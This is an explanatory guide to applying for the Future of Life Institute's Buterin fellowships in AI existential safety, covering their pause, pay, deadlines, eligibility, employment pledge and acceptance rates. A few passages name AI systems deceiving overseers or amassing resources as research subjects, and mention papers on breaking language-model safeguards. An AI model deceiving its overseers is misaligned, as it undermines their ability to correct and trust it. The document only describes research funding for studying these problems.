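# Applying for the Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin Fellowships: requirements, selection and acceptance rates

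## The fellowships and their application calendar, 2021 to 2026

The Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety pay PhD students and postdoctoral researchers to study how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and how to make one less likely. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, has run them since 2021. They are currently closed. FLI took no applications in autumn 2026 and has given no date for reopening. The most recent rules are from the round that opened in autumn 2025, and FLI has not promised to keep them if the fellowships return.

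FLI announced the pause on its *Fellowships* page and repeated the notice on each fellowship's page. It says the pause is "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future", that it has no timeline to share, and that prospective applicants should plan accordingly. The notice is undated, but it was up by 1 August 2026 and still there on 25 November. FLI refers people to its newsletter for updates, and none of the issue headlines published there by 5 December 2026 concerns a reopening. This is weaker evidence than the notice itself, because a headline doesn't cover everything in an issue.

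FLI does not explain what prompted the reassessment. It writes warmly about the fellows it has funded, and the word "pause" suggests that it expects to do more with the programme, but it makes no commitment. The notice covers only new applications and announces no change for current fellows. Students who want to start a PhD in autumn 2027 mostly apply in the autumn and winter of 2026, so unless FLI runs a round outside its usual season, that year's entrants will need other funding. If FLI reopened on its old calendar in autumn 2027, the first new students to benefit would be those starting in autumn 2028.

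### FLI and the origin of the programme

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Its stated mission is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. Most of its work falls outside academic funding, including lobbying governments on AI law, campaigning against autonomous weapons, running a podcast and publishing ratings of AI companies' safety practices. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, FLI spent about $17.4 million that year, including about $8.4 million on grantmaking, which includes the fellowships.

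Very little of that money came from donations made in the same year. FLI's income in 2024 was about $85,000, and it covered the rest from an endowment. The endowment is part of a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, which FLI set aside to support its work over the long term. FLI calls the gift a "major unconditional contribution", so it is free to change the fellowships' terms or stop them. Because FLI relies largely on the endowment, there is no particular reason to read the pause as a sign that a donor has withdrawn, although FLI's notice does not discuss the programme's finances.

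The fellowships began as part of a multi-year, $25 million grants programme for reducing existential risk, which Gilgallon (2021) announced in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*. Existential risk is the risk of events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Gilgallon credited the money to Buterin and the community around the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. FLI planned to spend it on "Shiba Inu Grants" for projects, especially research, and "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" for people at the start of their careers. The plan for the fellowships was much looser than it later became. FLI thought they might fund high-school summer programmes and college internships as well as graduate students and postdocs, and their subject was existential risk in general, with considerable emphasis on international cooperation.

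By the autumn FLI had settled on AI and on two academic tracks. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, presented the $25 million on FLI's podcast with Andrea Berman and Daniel Filan of the grants team, and in its notes to that episode the Future of Life Institute describes the whole scheme as an AI existential safety programme. The call for applications was circulating by 23 September 2021, the date of *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, where several fellows later studied. In *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, Gilgallon (2021) told readers to look out for the launch of the other parts of the grants programme, so the fellowships were the first part to open. Almost 100 people applied in that first round, according to Gilgallon (2021) in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*.

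FLI now runs the Buterin Fellowships in partnership with the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF), according to both fellowship pages. Neither page says when the partnership began or what BAIF contributes. The call for the 2023 round, posted by a forum user named mmfli, does not mention BAIF, but ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*, a funding bulletin for the 2025 round, mentions the partnership. BAIF may therefore have joined between those two rounds, but this is a guess, since the forum post could have left out an existing partner.

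### What the two tracks pay

The PhD fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and pays a living stipend. The stipend is $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page. Fellows also receive a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing, and invitations to events where they can meet other researchers in the field.

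The postdoctoral fellowship pays twice the stipend, $80,000 a year in the same three countries, and also comes with a $10,000 research fund and the same invitations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. It lasts up to three years, but ResearchConnect and mmfli note that FLI renews it annually if progress reports are satisfactory, so it is effectively one year of funding with two likely renewals.

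It is unclear whether the PhD stipend is a fixed $40,000 or a maximum. FLI's page lists a "$40,000 annual stipend", but the calls for earlier rounds offered to cover tuition, fees and the stipend of the student's own programme "up to $40,000". Under the older wording, a student whose department pays $35,000 might well receive $35,000, while under the newer wording that student would get the full $40,000. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* and ResearchConnect both still used "up to" in their notices for the 2025 round, so applicants may want to ask FLI which applies.

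It is also unclear whether the research fund is annual or a single sum, and this makes a larger difference to the total. The Center for Human-Compatible AI described it in 2021 as $10,000 a year, while FLI's own pages mention "a $10,000 fund" without giving a period. If the fund is annual, a five-year PhD fellowship at the full stipend comes to $250,000 on top of tuition and fees, and a three-year postdoctoral fellowship comes to $270,000. If it is a single sum, the totals are $210,000 and $250,000. The earlier calls put the fund in the same sentence as the "annual funding", which suggests that it is yearly but does not prove it.

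FLI adjusts the stipend to local conditions outside the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, but its calls give no formula or local rates. It accepts host universities anywhere in the world and lists a fellow from its first class at ETH Zurich, so it has presumably made such adjustments already. The standard stipends were $40,000 and $80,000 in both September 2021 and the round that closed in January 2026, although American consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth over that period.

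The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page describes a fellowship separate from both tracks. It offers PhD students the same pay for research on reducing AI risks in US-China relations. It does not carry Buterin's name, but it is under the same pause.

### Deadlines by round

FLI set separate deadlines for the two tracks in each round whose dates are known. The table lists each round under the autumn it opened, but FLI names each class of fellows after the following year, so the fellows chosen in the 2021 round are the class of 2022.

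| Round | PhD deadline | Postdoctoral deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 29 October 2021 | 5 November 2021 | Gilgallon |
| 2022 | 15 November 2022 | 2 January 2023 | Chen and Jin |
| 2023 | 16 November 2023 | 2 January 2024 | mmfli |
| 2024 | not confirmed | not confirmed | |
| 2025 | 21 November 2025 | 5 January 2026 | ResearchConnect |
| 2026 | no round | no round | Future of Life Institute |

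The source for 2022 is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Cynthia Chen and Zhijing Jin, two fellows from the first class, advertising the next round. The Future of Life Institute lists PhD fellows in a class of 2025, so there was also a round in 2024. Judging by the rounds before and after it, the PhD deadline was probably in the second half of November 2024 and the postdoctoral deadline in the first days of January 2025. In the 2023 and 2025 rounds, applications closed at 11:59 pm Eastern Time, which is already the next day in Europe and Asia.

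### How the PhD deadline fits the admissions season

Doctoral programmes in the United States generally admit students once a year. Most computer science departments close applications in December for entry the following autumn, send offers between January and March, and give admitted students until 15 April to decide. Dates in Britain and continental Europe vary more. FLI's deadline is in November, a few weeks before most US departments' deadlines, so prospective students have to prepare their fellowship and university applications at the same time and apply to FLI before they know whether any university will admit them. FLI allows for this by making the funding conditional on later admission.

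*FLI AI Safety Grants*, a listing on the commercial grant-search site Granted AI, reproduces FLI's call for the 2025 round, which says that FLI would interview short-listed applicants and make offers by the end of March 2026. Granted AI warns that the listing may be out of date, but much of the extract matches FLI's own page word for word, so the timetable is probably genuine too. An offer at the end of March leaves about two weeks before 15 April, which is enough time for a student to weigh the funding when choosing between admissions, or to tell an interested professor who has no money that they now have funding. It helps less where a department settles its admissions in February and needs to know by then who will pay.

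FLI reimburses short-listed applicants for the application fees of up to five PhD programmes, which can total several hundred dollars in the United States. Applicants pay these fees when they apply to the universities, which may be before FLI has finished its short-list, so they may have to pay without knowing whether they can claim the money back.

The first round may have worked a little differently. Its PhD deadline was 29 October, more than three weeks earlier in the year than the 2025 deadline, and FLI promised short-listed applicants an information session about research groups suited to work on AI existential safety. Such a session is most useful to applicants who have not yet chosen where to apply, and the October deadline left some time to hold one before December. Chen and Jin repeated the promise in 2022, as did mmfli in 2023, though by then the deadline had moved to mid-November,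 which left less time. By the 2025 round, FLI's page no longer listed the session among the benefits. FLI has not linked this change to the later deadline. Students applying under the later rules had to work out on their own which supervisors to approach, before hearing from FLI.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI described the first round as meant for people starting in 2022, not for existing PhD students. Later calls also include existing students who lack other funding for this kind of research, and the admissions season hardly matters for them.

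Postdoctoral appointments have no common season, and FLI moved the postdoctoral deadline further than the PhD deadline. In 2021 it came one week after the PhD deadline. In each later round with known dates, it came about six and a half weeks after, just past the New Year. Chen and Jin gave autumn 2023 as the start of the appointments with a deadline of 2 January 2023, which left successful applicants some months to arrange the post with a host university.

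University offices may close for the holidays just before a deadline in the first week of January. A university that handles the application can also set its own deadline well ahead of FLI's. The University at Albany's notice for the 2025 round, *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* (sic), gives an internal deadline of 19 December 2025, seventeen days before FLI's. The university also told applicants to fill in a request form immediately, so that the office could assign them a research administrator, and to hand over every document in final form at least five days before the submission deadline.

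## What applicants must show, submit and agree to

### What counts as AI existential safety research

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funds only AI existential safety research through these fellowships, so applicants first have to check that their project qualifies. FLI's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers two kinds of research, and a project can qualify as either. The first analyzes the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and which types of research could make one less likely. The second is technical research that could, if it succeeded, help humanity reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI to "extremely low levels". FLI asks only that the research could help, so a PhD project that contributes to a larger effort should be enough.

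FLI's examples of analysis include listing technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce the risk, or arguing that the existing lists are misguided. Another is specifying which properties of an AI system make a catastrophe much more or less likely, and finding ways to measure them. The technical examples include interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and verification (checking that a system will meet some requirement). They also include designing objectives that give an AI system no incentive to deceive its overseers or amass resources, developing mathematical frameworks for analysing advanced AI, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattack. Researchers can also solve problems that the risk analysts have identified as important, or build benchmarks that make those problems easier for others to work on.

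Work on preventing lesser harms does not automatically count. Examples are preventing collisions between self-driving cars, or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending. Work on making AI systems more competent in general, for example by improving generative models, does not automatically count either. Both kinds can still qualify as part of a "coherent plan" for generalising the work and using it to minimise existential risk, though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't define such a plan any further. On its current PhD page, FLI also says that it considers work on lesser harms valuable but outside the fellowship's scope, a sentence that was not in the 2023 text.

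Two invented proposals illustrate which research probably qualifies. Suppose a student wants to find the internal patterns that accompany deceptive answers in a language model, and test whether they also predict deception in situations unlike the training data. This closely matches the wording of the technical branch. Interpretability counts to the extent that it helps researchers judge whether a system could cause a catastrophe in new situations, and deceiving human overseers is one of FLI's own examples of risky behaviour. A proposal to map how an image classifier tells dog breeds apart might use identical methods, but it would need an argument for why the results matter to existential risk.

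Another student might propose making a video generator produce sharper footage with less computing power. This proposal would fail as it stands, because FLI lists better generative modelling among the work that doesn't automatically count. Adding a closing paragraph about safety probably wouldn't change that. The proposal would have a better chance if it used the generator to create rare and dangerous test situations for AI agents, named the failures being tested for, and explained how finding them would lower existential risk. The research would then be about testing, with the generator only as a tool. FLI has published no decisions on borderline proposals that would confirm or correct these readings.

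The programme's listed results suggest that FLI reads its definition fairly broadly. Some papers clearly fit it, such as those on breaking the safeguards of language models. Others, from a group called the Jinesis AI Lab, cover political bias in language models and content moderation in different countries, which are much less directly linked to extinction. But a list of papers doesn't show what a winning proposal looked like, and fellows may well have changed their original plans.

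It is less clear whether people outside computer science can apply. The risk-analysis branch isn't limited to technical work, which might leave room for a philosopher, but FLI lists both Buterin Fellowships under "Technical". A reader of *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, mmfli's post of the 2023 call, asked whether applicants from other fields doing relevant work were eligible, but the question has no reply there.

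### Who can apply

The fullest public version of the eligibility rules comes from the 2023 round. PhD applicants must already be graduate students or be applying to PhD programmes. To receive the money, winners must be admitted to a programme, work on AI existential safety research, and have an advisor who confirms to FLI that they will support that research. A student with several advisors needs this confirmation from all of them, and a student who changes advisor needs it from the new one to keep the fellowship.

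In some departments, first-year PhD students rotate between research groups before choosing a supervisor, so they can't yet name one. FLI makes an exception for these students and asks for an "existence proof", meaning confirmation from one of the professors that they support the student.

Postdoctoral applicants must also find a host mentor before they apply. The mentor, normally a university professor, must commit in writing to mentor and support their AI existential safety research if they win. Under the 2023 rules, this included making sure the fellow had office space and was welcomed into the local research community. Harvard University's funding notice for its researchers, *Future of Life Institute*, also includes the mentor requirement and adds that applicants can come from anywhere in the world.

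An applicant who knows no suitable professor can start with the *AI Existential Safety Community*, a directory that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommends to applicants on both tracks for finding a faculty mentor. The published rules don't require a mentor to be listed there. To attract professors to the directory, FLI advertises "free funding" for their graduate students and postdocs through the Buterin Fellowships, though the students and postdocs must still win a fellowship to receive it.

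FLI changed its rule on current PhD students while the first round was open. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice of 23 September 2021 excluded them. By 4 October, more than three weeks before the deadline, FLI had opened the PhD fellowship to existing students who would not otherwise have funding for AI existential safety research. It doesn't seem to have explained why. The change let in people who had begun a PhD on another subject, or whose money for safety work was running out. Chen and Jin repeated the wider rule in their post about the 2022 round, and ResearchConnect included a similar condition in its 2025 notice.

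### The research statement and other documents

The main document is the research statement, in which applicants describe the research they propose to do. Current graduate students must also explain in it how the fellowship would enable their AI existential safety research, either by letting them continue it when no other funding is currently available or by letting them switch into the area.

A third-year student on a computer vision grant who wants to move to interpretability therefore has a straightforward case, even though they already have an income. The case is weak, however good the research is, if the student's supervisor can pay for their safety research until graduation.

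FLI has also asked for "a technical specification of the proposed research", but offers no public template or example. As in an ordinary grant application, this probably means saying which models or data the student will use, what they will build or try to prove, and what result would count as success.

FLI doesn't say on its two fellowship pages how long the research statement can be, how many reference letters are needed, who sends them, when they are due, or whether applicants need a CV or a transcript. FLI took applications through an online grants site, so applicants in past rounds presumably found these rules in the form. The only letter FLI publicly requires is the host mentor's written commitment, which may not count as a reference.

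For comparison, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds PhD students working on cooperation between AI systems and people, asked applicants in 2024 for a CV, a two-page research proposal, two reference letters and answers to a few short questions. Someone preparing for a possible future FLI round could reasonably start with similar materials, but FLI may ask for others.

The University at Albany describes the postdoctoral competition as a single-step process, so applicants send a full application with no preliminary proposal. Albany set an early internal deadline, and other universities may do the same, so postdoctoral applicants should ask the host's research office about this when they first approach a mentor. Internal deadlines mostly don't affect prospective PhD students, because they don't yet have a host university.

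### The objection that the rules discourage exploratory work

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen criticised two of these requirements, the advisor confirmation and the technical specification, in the comments under *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a report that yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) published on the forum LessWrong. He favours theoretical work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He thinks that most current researchers study what they can easily measure in today's models and neglect the harder questions about how minds work. He wanted funders to support talented newcomers for about three years, with little evaluation, while they looked for new approaches.

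Benson-Tilsen called the advisor confirmation "extremely reasonable (even necessary)" but also a major problem. He argued, though he wasn't sure, that academics have an incentive to be dishonest if it brings in money for their students. A professor might therefore promise to support open-ended research and then push the student towards publishable papers. He knew roughly a dozen of the professors in FLI's directory at least slightly, and guessed that "maybe 1.5ish" of them would happily support a truly exploratory student. Another commenter went through the same directory and found three or four professors to recommend, provided they accepted the exploratory goals in advance and required few or no publications.

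He objected to the technical specification because the research he wanted to fund was not, in his words, "something someone can already write a technical specification of". He thinks most of the questions are still open, and a student would have to answer them before knowing exactly which experiments to run.

Ryan Kidd, a co-author of the report who works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, replied. Kidd had brought up the Buterin PhD Fellowship as a good example, because a student with guaranteed funding is freer to explore. He doubted that giving young researchers stipends for one to three years with no questions asked would work without good mentorship, ways to find out whether their ideas were working, a support system and, in some cases, access to the most advanced AI models. He thought this would be true even if he had far more money to give away.

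Kidd was answering the case for unconditional stipends and didn't defend the technical specification itself. Neither of them had data on people FLI had turned down or people who never applied, so the size of the effect is unknown. FLI's offer of free funding lends some support to Benson-Tilsen's worry about incentives, because a professor who gets a student at no cost has little reason to refuse the confirmation. The confirmation therefore probably keeps few applicants out but also gives FLI little information about how much freedom the student will have.

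The specification looks like the more serious obstacle. FLI's definition covers some of the work Benson-Tilsen has in mind, since one of its examples is arguing that the accepted problems are misguided, but such work is hard to specify in advance. An applicant could perhaps specify the question, the first year's work and the findings that would make them change course, but FLI hasn't indicated whether that would be enough.

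### Progress reports

Under the 2023 rules, PhD fellows must send FLI a report of about one page by 1 July each year to show that they are still eligible. Postdoctoral fellows need a satisfactory progress report for each annual renewal. FLI also expects fellows on both tracks to take part in annual workshops and other events.

One page a year is light by the standards of research grants. FLI hasn't published what makes a report satisfactory, and Benson-Tilsen, who thought the requirement fair, complained that it needed "more clarity on what is expected, and what is not expected". The lack of clarity matters most to a fellow whose first idea has failed, because the public rules don't bar a change of topic within FLI's definition but don't guarantee continued funding after one.

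### The employment pledge

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) requires anyone who wins a PhD or postdoctoral fellowship to pledge that, if they take a job at certain AI companies within two years of completing it, they will donate half of their gross pay each month. This includes half of any bonuses or stock options, and the charity must be acceptable to both the fellow and FLI. The pledge covers companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities) and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation of AI. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

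This makes working there far less lucrative but doesn't ban it. It applies even to jobs on safety teams. The wording doesn't clearly cover a summer internship during the fellowship, because the two years begin when the fellowship ends. It is also unclear how the condition applies to someone who leaves a PhD early and so never completes the fellowship.

FLI gives its reason in the pledge, where fellows acknowledge its assessment that such a move is "a net negative for humanity". FLI also says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". It doesn't spell out the conflict, but a student who hopes for a very well-paid job at an AI company may hesitate to publish work that embarrasses that company. The pledge also fits FLI's wider position that companies are developing the most advanced AI in "an unsafe and unaccountable manner".

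FLI hasn't published the date it added the pledge. The notices from 2021, 2022 and 2023 don't mention it, so FLI probably introduced it after the 2023 call. ResearchConnect's notice for the 2025 round doesn't mention it either, but that notice is a short summary and could easily have omitted it. The pledge appears on pages that still show the 2025 round's deadlines, which suggests that it applied to that round. It is unclear whether the pledge binds earlier fellows. FLI's page for its US-China governance fellowship has no such pledge.

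Public reaction from fellows or the companies is hard to find, but the underlying disagreement is older than the pledge, and much of it appears in the 2024 LessWrong discussion. People in the field told yams and colleagues in interviews that safety teams at the leading AI companies had a large backlog of experiments that experienced researchers could help clear. If that research reduces the risk, keeping former fellows away from it has a downside. One commenter argued that the fewer safety-minded people want to work at OpenAI, the stronger the case for any one of them to go.

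Another commenter replied that junior safety staff have almost no power to change a company from within, could do useful work elsewhere and, worse, help the company look more responsible than it is by being there. This is close to FLI's position. A third was much more hostile to OpenAI than to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, a distinction absent from FLI's pledge.

Research done inside a company can still reach other researchers. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have joined its own fellows programme for safety research since early 2025, and that over 65% of them have published work from it. This doesn't answer FLI's objection that the move does harm overall, whatever the individual publishes.

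The pledge could cost an individual fellow a lot of money. For example, a hypothetical fellow might finish at the end of June 2027 and join Anthropic on 1 January 2028 with a salary of $300,000 and no stock or bonus. The pledge would cost them $12,500 a month, or $150,000 a year. It applies to gross pay, so the amount they keep depends heavily on tax. If they paid 35% in tax and got no tax relief on the donation, they would keep $45,000 of the $300,000. With full relief at the same rate, they would keep $97,500.

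The published wording sets no end date for the donations. The two-year limit applies to when the fellow takes the job. FLI may have meant the donations to stop when the two years are over, in which case the fellow in the example would give $225,000 over 18 months, slightly more than the $200,000 that five years of the full PhD stipend would have paid. Read literally, the pledge lasts as long as the job does, and the fellow would give $750,000 over five years at the same salary. A fellow who waited until July 2029 to start the same job would owe nothing on either reading.

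## How applications are judged and how many succeed

About one application in ten succeeded in the first round of the Buterin Fellowships. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the first winners, eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow. An external review panel of 25 academics selected them from almost 100 applications. The applications came from 18 countries, according to Gilgallon. Nobody outside FLI can calculate the rate for later rounds, because FLI has published the number of winners but not the number of applicants.

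### The external review panel

Daniel Filan of the grants team explained on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that referees in that round had until 5 November 2021, a week after the PhD deadline, to send recommendation letters. By 10 December the panel was reviewing applications for both tracks.

FLI hasn't published how the panel divided the 95 applications among its 25 academics. One reader per application would have meant about four applications per academic, and three readers would have meant about eleven. Reading all 95 would have been a lot of work for each academic when there were only nine awards, so each application probably went to a few readers. Some of those readers may have worked in a different area of AI from the applicant.

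It's also unclear who had the final say. Jones wrote that the panel selected the fellows, but FLI's *2022 Annual Report* says "We selected 8 PhD Fellows". Both could be true if the panel ranked the applications and FLI approved the top of the list, which is a common arrangement. FLI staff could then have overruled the panel, but there is no evidence that they did.

FLI hasn't named the panel members or published their scoring criteria. It also kept reviewers anonymous, as is common for research grants, in an earlier programme for AI safety projects, described in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015). Applicants to that programme sent an initial proposal, and FLI invited some of them to send a full one. Outside experts, mostly professors with some from industry, reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel ranked the results using criteria from the published call.

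None of this shows how FLI judged the fellowships six years later. The 2015 call listed its criteria, but FLI's fellowship pages only define eligible research and list some conditions. One 2015 criterion, potential impact per dollar requested, would make little sense for a fellowship with standard pay.

The public rules don't cover conflicts of interest among reviewers either. Few academics worked on AI existential safety in 2021, so a panel of 25 could easily have included an applicant's prospective supervisor. Funders normally ask such a reviewer to stand aside, and FLI may have done so. Five of the nine winners were at the University of California, Berkeley, or about to start there. This doesn't necessarily indicate favouritism, because Berkeley is home to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and probably attracted many of the applicants. It is impossible to tell whether Berkeley did unusually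 well without knowing where the unsuccessful applicants wanted to study.

FLI's annual reports name the fellows from the next two rounds but don't describe how FLI chose them. An outside researcher helped review PhD applications in at least one later round. They found most of the applications they read outstanding and noticed that they came mainly from a handful of universities. FLI hasn't said whether the panel still had 25 members or kept any of the original ones.

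### What the first panel chose

According to Jones's list, the first PhD fellows' subjects included interpretability, safe reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error without letting it do harm), robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and connections between language processing and causality. The postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, researched agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions.

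The panel gave Stiennon an award, so it was evidently willing to fund theory, at least at postdoctoral level. This is relevant to Benson-Tilsen's worry that FLI's rules discourage exploratory research, but it is harder to tell whether a new PhD student with an equally abstract project would have had the same chance.

Five of the eight PhD fellows also won a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) lists these five among its eleven new machine learning fellows and states that FLI and Open Philanthropy split the funding for the five equally. It mistakenly calls them "Postdoctoral" Buterin fellows, but all five are on FLI's PhD list.

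Open Philanthropy did publish its criteria for choosing fellows, which were academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI central to their research. FLI's panel may have valued similar qualities, given how many people won both awards, but the two funders may not have chosen independently. Andrea Berman of FLI's grants team said on the October 2021 podcast that FLI was already talking with other funders about supporting people together.

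The five shared fellows also show how much experience some winners had. Two of them, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin, were already PhD students when Open Philanthropy described them. The other three were about to start, and all had some background in the field:

- Cynthia Chen had been an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI.
- Erik Jenner had worked with the same centre on reward learning, which means inferring what people want an AI system to do.
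- Johannes Treutlein was already researching how to develop models whose objectives carry over reliably to new situations.

Lacking such experience doesn't necessarily rule an applicant out. These five had also impressed a second funder, so they may have had stronger credentials than the rest of the class, and similar information about unsuccessful applicants isn't public.

### The short-list and interviews

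FLI short-lists some PhD applicants before it makes awards, and refunds their fees for up to five PhD applications. It has done this since the first round, according to *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021), a forum post by someone helping to run the programme. The refund doesn't depend on winning a fellowship. FLI's postdoctoral page lists no equivalent benefit.

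In the early rounds, FLI offered an information session on research groups. It may have been useful even to people who didn't win a fellowship, because they could still apply to those groups with other funding.

FLI hasn't published how many people it short-lists, so an applicant can infer little about their chances from being short-listed. For example, the eight people who won PhD fellowships in the first round would be half of a short list of 16 but only a fifth of a short list of 40.

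The main evidence that FLI interviews applicants is Granted AI's copy of the 2025 call, which mentions a plan to do so. FLI's own fellowship pages don't mention interviews, and accounts from applicants are hard to find, so it is unclear whether earlier rounds included any interviews, who conducted them, or what they covered.

FLI also doesn't say on these pages whether unsuccessful applicants receive feedback or can apply again. In 2015 it generally gave little feedback on initial project proposals, but that was a different programme with a second stage. Applicants can email questions to the grants team at the address on both pages.

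### When applicants hear the result

FLI's public announcements are a poor guide to when applicants hear back. The newsletter naming the first winners came out on 1 August 2022, nine months after the PhD deadline, but successful students presumably heard much earlier, in time to accept a university's offer that spring.

Open Philanthropy dates its 2022 awards to April, which suggests that FLI had chosen at least the five shared fellows by then, though Open Philanthropy could have added the note about shared funding later.

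FLI apparently aimed to make offers by the end of March 2026 in the latest round, but it isn't clear whether it did. Decision dates for the rounds in between aren't public, and FLI's annual reports list only the year it announced each class.

### The acceptance rate in the first round

"Almost 100" applications could reasonably mean anything from 90 to 99. Nine awards would then give an acceptance rate between 9.1% and 10%.

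The overall acceptance rate combines two competitions that may have differed a lot in difficulty, and FLI hasn't published the number of applications for each. If 80 of the 95 applicants wanted a PhD fellowship and 15 a postdoctoral one, the rates were 10% and about 7%. If the split was 60 and 35, they were about 13% and 3%. The postdoctoral track had the lower acceptance rate if it drew 11 or more of the 95 applications.

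FLI doesn't seem to have picked so few winners because it had a fixed number of places. When the host of the October 2021 podcast asked how much money was on offer, the grants team said it had no particular budget, beyond not spending more than the whole $25 million. The team didn't expect to run out of money for "really good applicants". If FLI kept to this, it judged applicants more against a standard than against each other, and a stronger field could have produced more winners.

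FLI paid the full cost of three PhD fellows in the first class and half the cost of the other five, the equivalent of five and a half PhD fellowships.

### Why later acceptance rates are unknown

The first class is still by far the largest. The table uses the lists on the Future of Life Institute's PhD and postdoctoral pages.

| Class | Round | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows | Total | Applications |
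|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | 8 | 1 | 9 | almost 100 |
| 2023 | 2022 | 3 | 1 | 4 | not published |
| 2024 | 2023 | 2 | 2 | 4 | not published |
| 2025 | 2024 | 2 | none listed | 2 | not published |
| 2026 | 2025 | none listed | none listed | none listed | not published |

The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* confirms the four fellows in the class of 2023, and its *2024 Annual Report* confirms the four in the class of 2024. Neither gives the number of applicants alongside the names. FLI publishes such figures for some other competitions. It reported 144 entries and 18 winning teams for a 2022 contest to imagine a good future with advanced AI, and more than 100 submissions and ten grants for a 2024 call on AI and the UN's development goals.

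In the report for 2023, FLI calls its fellowship programme "expanded", although the new class was less than half the size of the first. FLI probably meant the total number of people it had funded, which grew from nine to 13.

Class size alone doesn't show how competitive a round was. Four awards would mean an acceptance rate of 10% if there were 40 applications, but 2% if there were 200. A round with four winners would have matched the first round's rate with only 40 to 44 applications, and the round that produced the class of 2025 would have matched it with 20 to 22.

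Such a large drop in applications seems unlikely, at least for the later classes. Public interest in AI risk grew sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. This was too late to affect PhD applications for the class of 2023, but it probably brought more people into the field by the next round. The acceptance rates for the classes of 2024 and 2025 were therefore probably below 10%. This is only an estimate, since other funders or changes to FLI's conditions could have reduced applications.

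The number of fellows may also be lower than the number of offers. Some winners might have chosen other funding or failed to get into a PhD programme, and more recent ones might have refused the employment pledge. For example, if FLI made six offers to 100 applicants and four people accepted, 6% of applicants received an offer but 4% became fellows. All the names FLI announced for the first three classes still appear on its pages, so it doesn't seem to have removed anyone later, but the lists leave out anyone who declined an offer before the announcement.

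FLI hasn't explained why the classes became smaller. A shortage of money seems an unlikely reason, because even with tuition, an extra PhD fellow would have taken up only a small part of FLI's yearly spending on grants. FLI may instead have chosen to spend more of its budget elsewhere, raised its standards, or received fewer applications that met them.

FLI also hasn't explained the missing class of 2026. It took applications in the 2025 round, but its PhD page listed no winners from that round in August 2026, and its postdoctoral page listed none in October. The August gap means little by itself, since FLI didn't announce its first class until August 2022. A delay was a less convincing explanation by October, but FLI hasn't said that it made no awards, and it may not have updated the lists.
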